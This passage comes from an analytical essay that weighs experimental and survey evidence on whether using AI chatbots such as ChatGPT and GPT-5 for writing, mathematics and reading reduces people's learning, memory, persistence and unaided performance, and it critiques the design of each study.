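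The ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays and the no-tool group the most, with the search group in between. Kosmyna and colleagues connect this to a "diminished sense of cognitive agency". But the interview questions were about authorship, and as Stanković and colleagues point out, the answers may simply reflect how much of the essay each person had written.

Stanković and colleagues also think the paper tends to emphasise results that suit its hypothesis. For example, its discussion describes the no-tool group as more satisfied with their essays, but that group was the least satisfied in the first session and was never as satisfied as the search group.

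English teachers and a purpose-built AI judge marked the essays. According to the project page, the ChatGPT group also scored lower than the no-tool group, but Stanković and colleagues want a more systematic comparison of the two sets of marks before anyone concludes that ChatGPT made the writing better, worse or just different. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes another experiment, with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT users got the highest essay marks of four groups but showed no matching gains in knowledge or in the ability to apply it elsewhere. This gap between performance and learning, described earlier, makes the marks in the MIT study less important.

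### The fourth session

The first three sessions compared people while they were using different tools, so only the fourth could show whether ChatGPT had any effect that lasted after people stopped using it.

When the nine former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, their brain connectivity rose, but it stayed below that of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this gap as under-engagement carried over from the earlier sessions. It could have a simpler explanation, because the former ChatGPT users were being recorded writing unaided for the first time, while the no-tool group had already done so three times. If connectivity changes as people get used to the task, the groups would differ even if ChatGPT had no lasting effect.

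Adam Green, a cognitive neuroscientist at Georgetown University, raises another possibility in Scientific American. Rewriting an essay on an old topic may draw on different mental resources than writing about a new one. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding participants who return to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, which would help separate the effect of switching tools from that of repeating a topic.

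Connectivity went up in the nine people who switched in the other direction when they started using ChatGPT. Slashdot's *MIT Experiment Finds ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Weakens Student Brain Connectivity and Memory* (2025) reports that it reached the highest totals in all four bands. If high connectivity is a sign of engagement, ChatGPT made these people more engaged. Kosmyna suggests that the timing of ChatGPT use might matter. That would fit Fourie's advice to write your own account before consulting a chatbot, since people who already have a view can compare the chatbot's text with it. But the tool's novelty could also explain the increase.

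The MIT paper contradicts itself on how accurately participants quoted their essays in this session. Stanković and colleagues noticed that former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT according to the results section, but less accurately according to the discussion. News reports repeated the version in the discussion. Slashdot reported that 78% of the former ChatGPT users could not recall a single sentence accurately, and Science Chronicle (2025) described their "poor content recall". The MIT paper's abstract also reports "higher memory recall" for the people who switched to ChatGPT.

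If the discussion section is right, people who had used ChatGPT remembered less even of an essay they wrote themselves, which would be a sign of lasting harm. There is no such sign if the results section is right, because the fourth session then repeats the first session's finding that people struggle to quote what ChatGPT helped them write.

Nine people per group were too few to settle the question anyway, because a simple comparison of averages would reach statistical significance only if the observed gap were at least about one standard deviation, twice the size of a medium effect. The participants who returned were also volunteers and may have differed from those who did not.

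As a test of unaided writing, the session had two flaws that more participants would not have fixed. The former ChatGPT users had already produced an essay on the topic, so they could reuse whatever they remembered of it. The researchers also had no unaided essay from these participants at the outset, so they could not tell whether the participants' writing had got worse. In a better design, everyone would write unaided on new topics before and after the practice period, and the markers would not know who had practised with AI.

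### How a preliminary result became a fact

The debt metaphor comes from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces it to Ward Cunningham, who used it in 1992 to describe the trade-off between releasing immature code quickly and risking problems that later bring development almost to a standstill. A debt in this sense must have later consequences. The first three sessions of the MIT study might show people taking on such a debt, but only the fourth could show its consequences.

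Later writers have used "cognitive debt" differently. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses it to mean a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. Meng defines it as the stock of AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, check or correct alone. Meng's definition is more useful for public reasoning than the original, because someone could test it by asking people to defend their letters without the chatbot.

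Another paper, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), on AI-assisted programming, treats the original claim as settled, describing cognitive debt as "demonstrated experimentally" in writing. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on the value of foundational knowledge, calls the evidence preliminary but reports a fall of up to 55% in "cortical activity", although Kosmyna and colleagues analysed connectivity and did not examine changes in the power of the brain waves.

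The press went further. *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025) is a typical headline, although the researchers had not tested critical thinking. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) say that the study does not show that language models make people "dumber". They ask journalists to avoid words such as "brain rot", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings", and complain that many people had used language models to summarise the paper. More than a year later, Betts (2026) still called the results "horrifying" in the headline of *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study*.

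The researchers bear some of the responsibility. Kosmyna told Time that she released the paper before peer review because she feared that some policymaker would soon decide to "do GPT kindergarten". A study of 54 adults writing SAT essays could do little to confirm or dispel that worry. The abstract states that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Describing lower connectivity as neural underperformance implies that it is worse, a view Kosmyna herself rejected when speaking to Scientific American. An early version of the abstract mentioned a "likely decrease in learning skills", but the project page now says only that more research is needed into "any potential changes".

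Brain data may have made the MIT study's claims more persuasive than they deserved to be. *The public find articles about education more convincing* (Jarrett, 2018) describes research in which people more readily believed claims that came with irrelevant neuroscience, although attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results. Learning and the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap* observes that even normally sceptical educators championed the study, which combined neuroscience with a conclusion many of them already believed.

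As of December 2026, there appears to be no journal version of the study, no published reply to Stanković and colleagues and no direct replication. *PAUSE*, a September 2026 paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, still cites the study as a preprint. A listing on China's national preprint platform is dated 31 December 2025, which may indicate a revised version, but the abstract is the same. In July 2025, a separate team published *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for a randomised experiment on AI, mental effort and analytical writing, but does not seem to have reported results.

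The study gives moderate support to the second link. People who had ChatGPT help with a short essay often copied its text, remembered little of the wording and did not regard the essay as fully their own. Someone who writes a letter to the council that way may struggle to defend it at a meeting, though the study doesn't show whether they would also forget their reasons. It offers almost no evidence for the third link, that delegation causes a lasting loss of skill. Researchers who had people practice writing cover letters with AI and then tested them without it found that their writing had improved.

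## The cover-letter experiments, where practice with AI improved unaided writing

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) reports three experiments in which participants practised rewriting cover letters and then took a writing test without AI. Those who had practised with an AI tool wrote better letters on the test than those who had practised alone. These results contrast with many young adults' views of AI, which the paper also reports. In October 2025, Gallup surveyed 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, and 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes them less smart and 62% that it makes them learn less.

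These results are the strongest evidence against the third link, the premise that practice lost through delegation lowers unaided performance.

### How the experiments worked

The three experiments followed much the same sequence. Participants recruited online first spent two minutes improving a bad cover letter. They then had a short lesson in five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use enough formatting but no more, and make it easy to respond. After practicing on another letter, they rewrote a new one without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

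The 2,238 people in Study 2 (the Gallup survey was Study 1) were randomly assigned to rewrite the practice letter with an AI tool, rewrite it alone or skip practice. The tool instantly rewrote a letter to follow the five principles, and the user could then edit the result. In one case it replaced a 61-word opening sentence with a short introduction and a list of three strengths.

The 2,997 people in Study 3 first rewrote the practice letter alone. They later improved their own draft with the AI tool, with Google Search, or with comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. The 2,003 people in Study 4 used the tool, worked alone, or read an AI-rewritten letter that they could not edit.

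GPT-4o scored every letter from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles, and the researchers averaged the scores. They also showed other people pairs of letters and asked which applicant they would rather interview. In the table, a positive effect size means the group who practised with AI wrote better letters, and the last column gives the share of these comparisons that each group's letters won.

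| Study | AI practice compared with | Unaided test (d) | A day later (d) | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Practising alone | 0.38 | 0.41 | 54% against 50% |
| 2 | No practice | 0.47 | 0.46 | 54% against 47% |
| 3 | Professional editors | 0.20 | Not tested | 51% against 51% |
| 3 | Google Search | 0.46 | Not tested | 51% against 47% |
| 4 | Practising alone | 0.34 | 0.29 | 51% against 47% |
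| 4 | Reading an AI example | −0.03 | −0.02 | 51% against 52% |

An effect of 0.38 would put about 65% of the AI group above the average of those who practised alone. When Lira and colleagues showed the design of Study 2 to 150 other people, 65% predicted the opposite, that practising alone would teach people more than practising with AI. Another 150 expected editors to be more helpful than the AI tool, and were willing to pay 38 cents for an editor's feedback and 28 cents for the tool's.

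The forecasters who worried about effort were partly right. In Study 2, the AI group finished practising about 26 seconds sooner than those who worked alone and rated their effort lower, at 5.9 out of 10 compared with 6.5. Lira and colleagues report that the AI group used roughly a quarter as many keystrokes, but their supplementary tables show averages of 383 for the AI group and 431 for those who worked alone, a difference of only 11%. The gap is much wider on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to people who type a lot, so many AI users probably typed very little while a few typed a lot. Of the AI users, 95% changed something in the tool's text before submitting it.

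### Learning from an example

Study 4 suggests why people who practiced with AI learned more despite doing less. Participants who only read the AI's version of the letter did no writing during practice and spent about three minutes less on it than people who worked alone. They still did just as well on the test as those who had used the tool, so almost all of the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example. An example shows how to apply a rule like "make the text easy to navigate," which is vague on its own.

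This fits the equation in the first section, where skill gained is proportional to effort times learning rate. Lira and colleagues make the same distinction between effort and the quality of the learning environment, though without a formula. In Study 2, people who practised alone spent 4.17 minutes on it and scored 0.12 points higher on the test than people who skipped practice. People who practised with AI spent 3.73 minutes and scored 0.60 points higher. If minutes measure effort, then roughly speaking, effort was 11% lower with AI, while the learning rate rose from about 0.03 to 0.16 points a minute.

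The fivefold increase is imprecise, because the gain from practising alone was too small to distinguish from zero. That small gain is also an important limit on the result, since the AI group gave up only a few minutes of practice that taught people almost nothing. Kuhn and Crowell's pupils got much better at argument over three years of practising it. Pupils who replaced that kind of practice with AI examples would give up much more learning, and the examples would have to teach them a great deal to make up for it.

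Lira and colleagues credit AI with giving learners personalised examples. In Study 3, the tool did this by rewriting each person's own draft. But in Study 4, people learned as much from reading a rewrite of a letter someone else supplied, and in Study 2, only 10% of AI users changed the supplied letter before giving it to the tool. A teacher could probably get a similar effect by handing out one well-chosen "before and after" pair. The example seems to need to match the task, because people searching the web could also find sample letters but learned less.

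The learning rate is also unlikely to stay so high, because the first well-organised letter a person sees may teach them a lot but the twentieth will not. Participants used the tool only once, and the last test came a day later, which is too soon to detect a slow decline. Lira and colleagues say that researchers still need to study repeated use, and that concern about AI as a crutch is justified when AI displaces effort without improving the learning experience. In an earlier summary, they called their findings an "existence proof" that AI can improve learning, which seems fair.

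### What the letters tested

The AI group improved mainly at layout. They learned to put important information where a reader could see it, and to use lists and bold type. In Study 2, they scored 1.1 points higher on formatting and 0.6 points higher on navigation than people who had practised alone. The gap on each of the other three principles was between 0.2 and 0.3 points, so formatting and navigation account for about 70% of the overall gain.

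The scoring also favoured the tool because the researchers had built it to apply the same five principles on which GPT-4o then marked the letters. This matters most in the comparison with editors, who may have cared about other qualities. The people choosing whom to interview showed no preference between the AI group's letters and those of people who had learned from editors. They did prefer the AI group's letters to those of people who had practised alone, so human readers also saw an improvement, though a small one.

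To check the automatic marks, Lira and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two human markers on a sample of 100 letters. It agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude mark the letters, and concluded that the effects were no weaker. In their own table for Study 2, however, the effect falls from 0.38 to 0.28, which is still a clear improvement.

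As with the essays in earlier sections, people's scores with the tool overstated how much they had learned. During practice, the AI group's letters scored about 1.5 points higher than those of people working alone. On the unaided test, the gap shrank by about two-thirds, to 0.5 points. The higher practice scores did not seem to make people overestimate their learning. The AI group thought they had learned about as much as everyone else, when they had learned more.

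Clear writing is part of public reasoning. The resident who opposes the street closure would benefit from putting the request at the top of the letter and separating the point about deliveries from the point about the neighbour who cannot walk far. But the resident first has to come up with those points, whereas participants in the cover-letter experiments rearranged a letter that already had a purpose and a set of claims. They did not have to judge whether a claim was true or work out how someone who disagreed would answer it.

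An example is also less useful for teaching these skills. A reader can see all of a letter's formatting, but only the argument about deliveries that the writer kept, not the five weaker ones the writer rejected or why. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, where the final answer often does not reveal how anyone reached it. Examples of argument probably have some use, since a pupil who has never seen a writer concede a point might learn from one that it is possible, but the cover-letter experiments provide no evidence on whether such examples help.

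### Essays and legal analysis after AI help

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave students a task closer to public reasoning. They asked 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont to spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay of about 500 words. One question listed technical, economic and policy barriers to carbon capture and asked which mattered most, with examples to support the answer. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those allowed to use it did. About a week later, everyone answered another essay question on the same topic without AI or any other resources.

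The students who had been free to use AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on unaided essays. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if AI access made no difference, so this is suggestive evidence at best. The biggest improvement was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 standard deviations). But an earlier version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, from July 2026, reported improvements in style and relevance, so the findings on which qualities improved deserve little weight.

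Since both essays covered the same topic, the students may simply have known more about carbon capture. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a factual test a week later. With AI available, students spent more of their time reading and searching and less of it writing. As with writing-to-learn, knowing more about a subject is different from reasoning better, and it may not help students reason about other issues.

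Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Most users (61%) worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them and most of the rest did both. Those who had it do the work submitted first essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were slightly worse than those of the students without AI, though not by enough to rule out chance. We would expect this if delegation improves the essay but teaches the writer nothing. But this group was only about half a dozen people, and they chose to delegate, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

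The time limit probably also makes AI look better than it would in ordinary use. Most students used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, so those with AI could spend any time it saved on reading. At home, a student who has a finished essay after five minutes can stop working. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will increase learning overall.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) tested law students on work that required more reasoning than a cover letter. Nick Bednar and three other professors at the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset and the other used it only for a final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The university's law school reports in *Research Insights* that students who used AI to synthesise legal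 materials did that task 50% to 70% better than the others, and faster. They also did better on a later legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI.

This experiment is the most relevant of these to public reasoning, because legal analysis usually involves applying rules to disputed facts and dealing with arguments for the other side. According to the abstract reproduced in *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), the professors tested whether early reliance on AI would impair students' reasoning at later stages of a project, and found that it did not. They suggest that AI gave students a stronger foundation for the later work. If so, the students may have understood the relevant law better without reasoning any better than before. A test on an unrelated case some weeks later would help show whether their reasoning had also improved.

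Experience may affect who benefits. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Autor's registered plan for the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a tool that drafts and criticises patent claims, which define what an invention covers. Perhaps only an experienced lawyer can tell why the tool's wording is better than their own. In the cover-letter experiments, weak writers gained as much as strong ones, but noticing formatting such as a list takes no expertise. If arguments are more like patent claims than like formatting, inexperienced writers will learn the least from AI's examples, even though they most need to learn.

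*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters who leads the conversation, the writer or the chatbot. With help from one of two chatbots, 79 medical and nursing students and recent graduates wrote roughly 150 words interpreting charts of a simulated hospital ward. One chatbot only answered questions, while the other asked guiding questions and commented on the answers. Everyone then interpreted a new set of charts alone. The guiding questions led to conversations with more reasoning, but the two groups' unaided writing did not differ measurably. Participants who knew more about generative AI did slightly better in the unaided task, particularly at critical thinking and combining evidence from the charts. Everyone practised with a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether AI help left people better or worse off than no help.

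All these tests took place within about a week of the AI help. *A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students in Japan for a semester as they wrote five short essays in English. Everyone wrote a first draft in class in 15 minutes, without AI. One group then revised it with feedback from ChatGPT and the other with a checklist. Thomas and Huntley compared only the first drafts and found no significant difference in quality between the groups. They conclude that ChatGPT polished the students' essays without making them better writers, but the result equally shows no detectable harm from several months of revising with ChatGPT.

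Neither conclusion is very secure. The researchers compared two existing class groups instead of assigning students individually, and they left out the final essay because its topic seemed harder. They scored length, range of vocabulary, relevance and errors on topics such as hobbies and summer plans, so they would not have detected a change in the students' ability to argue. The students also always wrote their own first draft, as Fourie recommends, and used AI to correct it. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone has ChatGPT write the draft.

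## What happens when AI help is taken away: experiments in mathematics and reading

People who practised cover letters with AI seem to have learned by studying what it wrote. In mathematics and reading, researchers have tested people who could take an answer from AI without studying anything, and many of them did worse once the AI was gone. Fraction problems have right answers, so researchers can easily check whether people can still solve them, although solving them isn't public reasoning. These experiments are the best evidence so far for the third link, the premise that delegation lowers unaided performance, but only some of that evidence concerns lasting loss.

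### Fractions and reading passages with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people got 15 fraction problems, which began with problems like 5/6 − 1/3 and became harder. About half the participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The control group had no AI at any point. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the 12th problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

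Participants could skip any problem. Their pay was fixed and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so someone who skipped was choosing not to try. Liu and colleagues therefore used skipping to measure persistence, the willingness to keep working on a hard task. The table shows how people did on the last three problems of each experiment, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Effect (d) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
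|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is much weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues wanted to study people who could do basic fractions, so they left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. The researchers removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The exclusions therefore removed the weakest people from the control group but left most of the weakest in the AI group.

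Suppose AI did no harm, but a quarter of the remaining AI group would have failed the check without AI. If those people solved none of the last three problems and everyone else solved 74%, like the control group, the AI group's average would be about 56%. The actual figure was 57%, so by this rough calculation, selection alone might explain the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, 12% and 13%. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions to the easy problems they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points. The effect is small, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the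 time if AI made no difference.

The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, skipping rose overall from 7% to 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Afterwards, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the tool. Most (61%) said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. The losses were concentrated among the people who got answers, who solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

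Participants chose for themselves whether to ask the AI for answers or hints, so the results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. People who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with. The groups had similar scores on the easy problems, but three easy problems are a weak test of motivation. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Having a sidebar they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start.

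The third experiment used reading questions from SAT practice material. Participants answered five questions with access to GPT-5 and then three without it. The control group had a sidebar of general test-taking tips, which was also removed for the last three questions. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time. On the last three questions, the AI group scored 13 points lower than the control group. The AI group skipped more questions, but answering all the extra skipped ones correctly would have closed only about half of that gap. They also answered more questions incorrectly.

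Reading is closer to public reasoning than fractions are, because the resident who opposes the street closure has to read the council's report and work out what it claims before replying. But the reading experiment had only 168 people and three questions each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations.

### Why people might give up sooner

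Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. One is that it changes how long people think a task should take. After they get several answers in seconds, spending a minute working something out feels slow. They become more inclined to give the next problem to AI, which makes unaided work feel even slower.

The other is that people learn what they are capable of by struggling with hard problems and sometimes succeeding. Someone who always takes the answer never finds out that they could have managed alone, so they give up too early. This resembles Smuha's account of students who stay insecure about their writing because they keep handing it to AI.

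Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation, and more ordinary ones are possible. Participants may have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through, or seen little reason to try harder for a fixed fee once the work became more difficult. The control group also lost a sidebar, but theirs had not been solving the problems for them.

The main limitation of all three experiments is that people took the test within minutes of losing the AI. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group had either missed practice that the control group got or was trying less hard. Missed practice is a loss, though people could make it up later. Reduced effort might wear off within hours, or it might grow with daily use. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell which, but warn that if the effects accumulate, they may be "profound and difficult to reverse".

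### A Turkish high school and a chatbot with guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) found a similar loss in an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a high school in Turkey. The 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils worked through practice problems, then took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so these pupils had more reason to try than Liu's participants did.

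The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints in small steps and never the full solution. Its instructions also included teachers' notes on the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils were likely to make.

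| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The paper's widely cited percentages come from these figures. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, and exam scores were 17% lower after GPT Base. The 17% drop is about five points from a low starting score, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the same as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

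GPT Base got only 51% of these problems right when the researchers asked it for the answers. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were copying those answers. The results suggest that pupils weren't learning its methods, so its mistakes probably didn't teach them wrong ones. On problems where its reasoning was often faulty, pupils who used it got worse practice scores but did no worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils this age should find arithmetic slips easier to catch. The chat records support this conclusion too, since pupils most often just asked GPT Base for the answer.

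This result is discouraging for human oversight. Pupils knew enough to catch at least some of the errors, and their grades depended on it, but they still missed many. A more accurate model would give them fewer wrong answers, but they would not necessarily learn more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 had the correct solutions, and people still did worse afterwards.

The guardrails prevented the harm, but pupils with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than pupils with textbooks, even though they had scored more than twice as high in practice. They sent more messages than pupils whose chatbot had no guardrails, and increasingly tried to solve the problems themselves. Since GPT Tutor had both the teachers' solutions and the instruction to give hints, the experiment can't show which of the two prevented the harm.

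Pupils also misjudged their own learning. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Pupils who don't notice that they have learned less have little reason to change how they use the tool.

Each exam took place in the same session as the practice, so this experiment also can't show how long the loss lasts. A test given that soon can be misleading, as with the tired ladder-climbers, who later caught up with the rested group.

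### Longer-term evidence

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Barcaui randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT and told the other half to use only course notes, books, articles and ordinary web searches. Forty-five days later, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68.

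The ChatGPT group also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly used their full 35 minutes, with or without AI, but Barcaui's could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped sooner. Adjusting for study time shrank the gap from 11 points to about 6.5. So part of the harm may come from people not using the time AI saves them to study more.

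The trial's result is hard to interpret because each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them. Most questions were therefore about topics the student had not prepared and could have learned about only from other people's talks or elsewhere. It isn't obvious why using ChatGPT for a talk on one topic would make a student worse at questions about the rest. Barcaui also didn't check whether the control group had avoided AI, although if some of them had used it, that would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups.

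Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, and illustrates this with curves that start both groups at 100%. But nobody tested the students when they finished preparing, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records of ordinary schoolwork from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The researchers couldn't see who was using AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem, say about mixing two liquids, into a chatbot and copy back the answer. A graph problem is much harder to hand over to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen.

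Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems, by 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students. There was no detectable change in fifth grade, where pupils are about ten and adults supervise them more closely. A relative fall would be expected if students were using chatbots. If they had simply become quicker, or courses easier, the time spent on both kinds of problem should have changed in the same way.

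Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Some students take it at home and others under supervision. At home, the time spent on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems. It did not fall under supervision, so students had not just become faster at word problems.

To see whether knowledge had suffered, the researchers used 6,698 supervised answers to questions the platform chose at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% right, they would now get about 53% right. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Among students who took the test without supervision, the odds rose by 85%.

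Rismanchian and colleagues consider this reversal strong evidence that AI caused both changes, because they know of no other explanation that predicts the whole pattern. The reversal is strong evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but the lower supervised scores could have another cause. For example, if students had become worse readers for some unrelated reason, they would do worse on word problems under supervision and could still do better at home with a chatbot. The records of correct answers also begin only in mid-2020, so most of the comparison period falls during the pandemic, when schooling was far from normal.

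The data on study time and knowledge also come from different students, so nobody can show that those who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Even so, the study makes it more likely that the losses in the randomised experiments also occur outside them. The evidence that study time fell is convincing, and Bastani's results would lead us to expect the fall in knowledge.

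### Surveys that cannot show direction

Two surveys are often cited alongside these experiments, though they are much weaker evidence of cause. For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited largely through social media. Those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, which he measured partly by self-report. Gerlich argues that AI use leads to cognitive offloading, which weakens critical thinking.

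A one-time survey cannot show that using AI weakens critical thinking, because weaker critical thinkers could be more inclined to use AI, or something else may affect both. In Gerlich's data, the youngest people used AI the most and had the lowest critical-thinking scores, while people with more education used it less and had higher scores. A 20-year-old may well score lower than a 50-year-old with a doctorate for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Almost half of the participants had doctorates, so they were not typical of the public. The figures also need to be read with care, since even the corrected version of the paper gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another.

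In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities how much they trusted and used generative AI. They also asked about three habits: reflecting on what one understands, wanting to know why something works, and questioning evidence. Students who trusted and routinely used AI reported weaker habits. Experience with AI didn't seem to protect them from this, and students who were more confident with computers were more prone to it.

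The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of the links in a diagram of causes. They drew the diagram beforehand, with arrows running from trust to use and from use to weaker habits. The estimates depend on those arrows being right, and the method can't show whether they should point the other way. Students who already don't care why a formula works may be more willing to let a chatbot apply it, and they would give much the same answers as students whose habits had been weakened by chatbot use.

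Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a possible cycle in which AI use weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. This is plausible, and close to Liu's first explanation for falling persistence. But researchers would have to follow the same students over time to observe it, and preferably test their reasoning instead of asking them how they think.

### Calculators and technology in old age

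Like the surveys, some of the best-known evidence on the other side does not establish cause and effect. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025), the large study of older adults mentioned in the first section, found that people who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. The link remained after adjustments for health and socioeconomic background. But people whose memory is failing may stop using computers, and Benge and Scullin say researchers still need to test which way the effect runs.

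Studies that follow people over time help only a little in separating cause from effect. According to *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, memory declined faster in older people who stopped shopping online. Losing the habit may have harmed their memory, or they may have stopped because shopping had become confusing. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same objection applies to Gerlich's conclusion. These studies also concern general technology use, which for many older people means email and online banking rather than having a machine write their arguments.

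The calculator research is more relevant, because it concerns pupils learning a skill. Two meta-analyses cited by Margondai and colleagues, from 1986 and 2003, found gains in problem-solving as well as in calculation, perhaps because pupils still had to decide which calculations to do. Liu's participants, by contrast, could hand the whole problem to the AI.

Liu and colleagues did not test a group that used calculators, though a calculator that handles fractions could have solved the problems in their first two experiments. People who lost such a calculator partway through might have done just as badly. The fraction experiments therefore show that taking answers from a tool can lower unaided performance, but not that AI is worse than older tools. A calculator could not have replaced AI in the reading experiment, which asked questions about a passage. Language models may differ from older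 tools mainly in how many tasks they let people hand over completely.

### How AI practice can both help and hurt

The cover-letter and fraction results are compatible because the AI's output was much more useful to learners in the first case. Learners can see from a well-organised letter how to organise their next one, but the answer 1/2 doesn't show them how to subtract 1/3 from 5/6.

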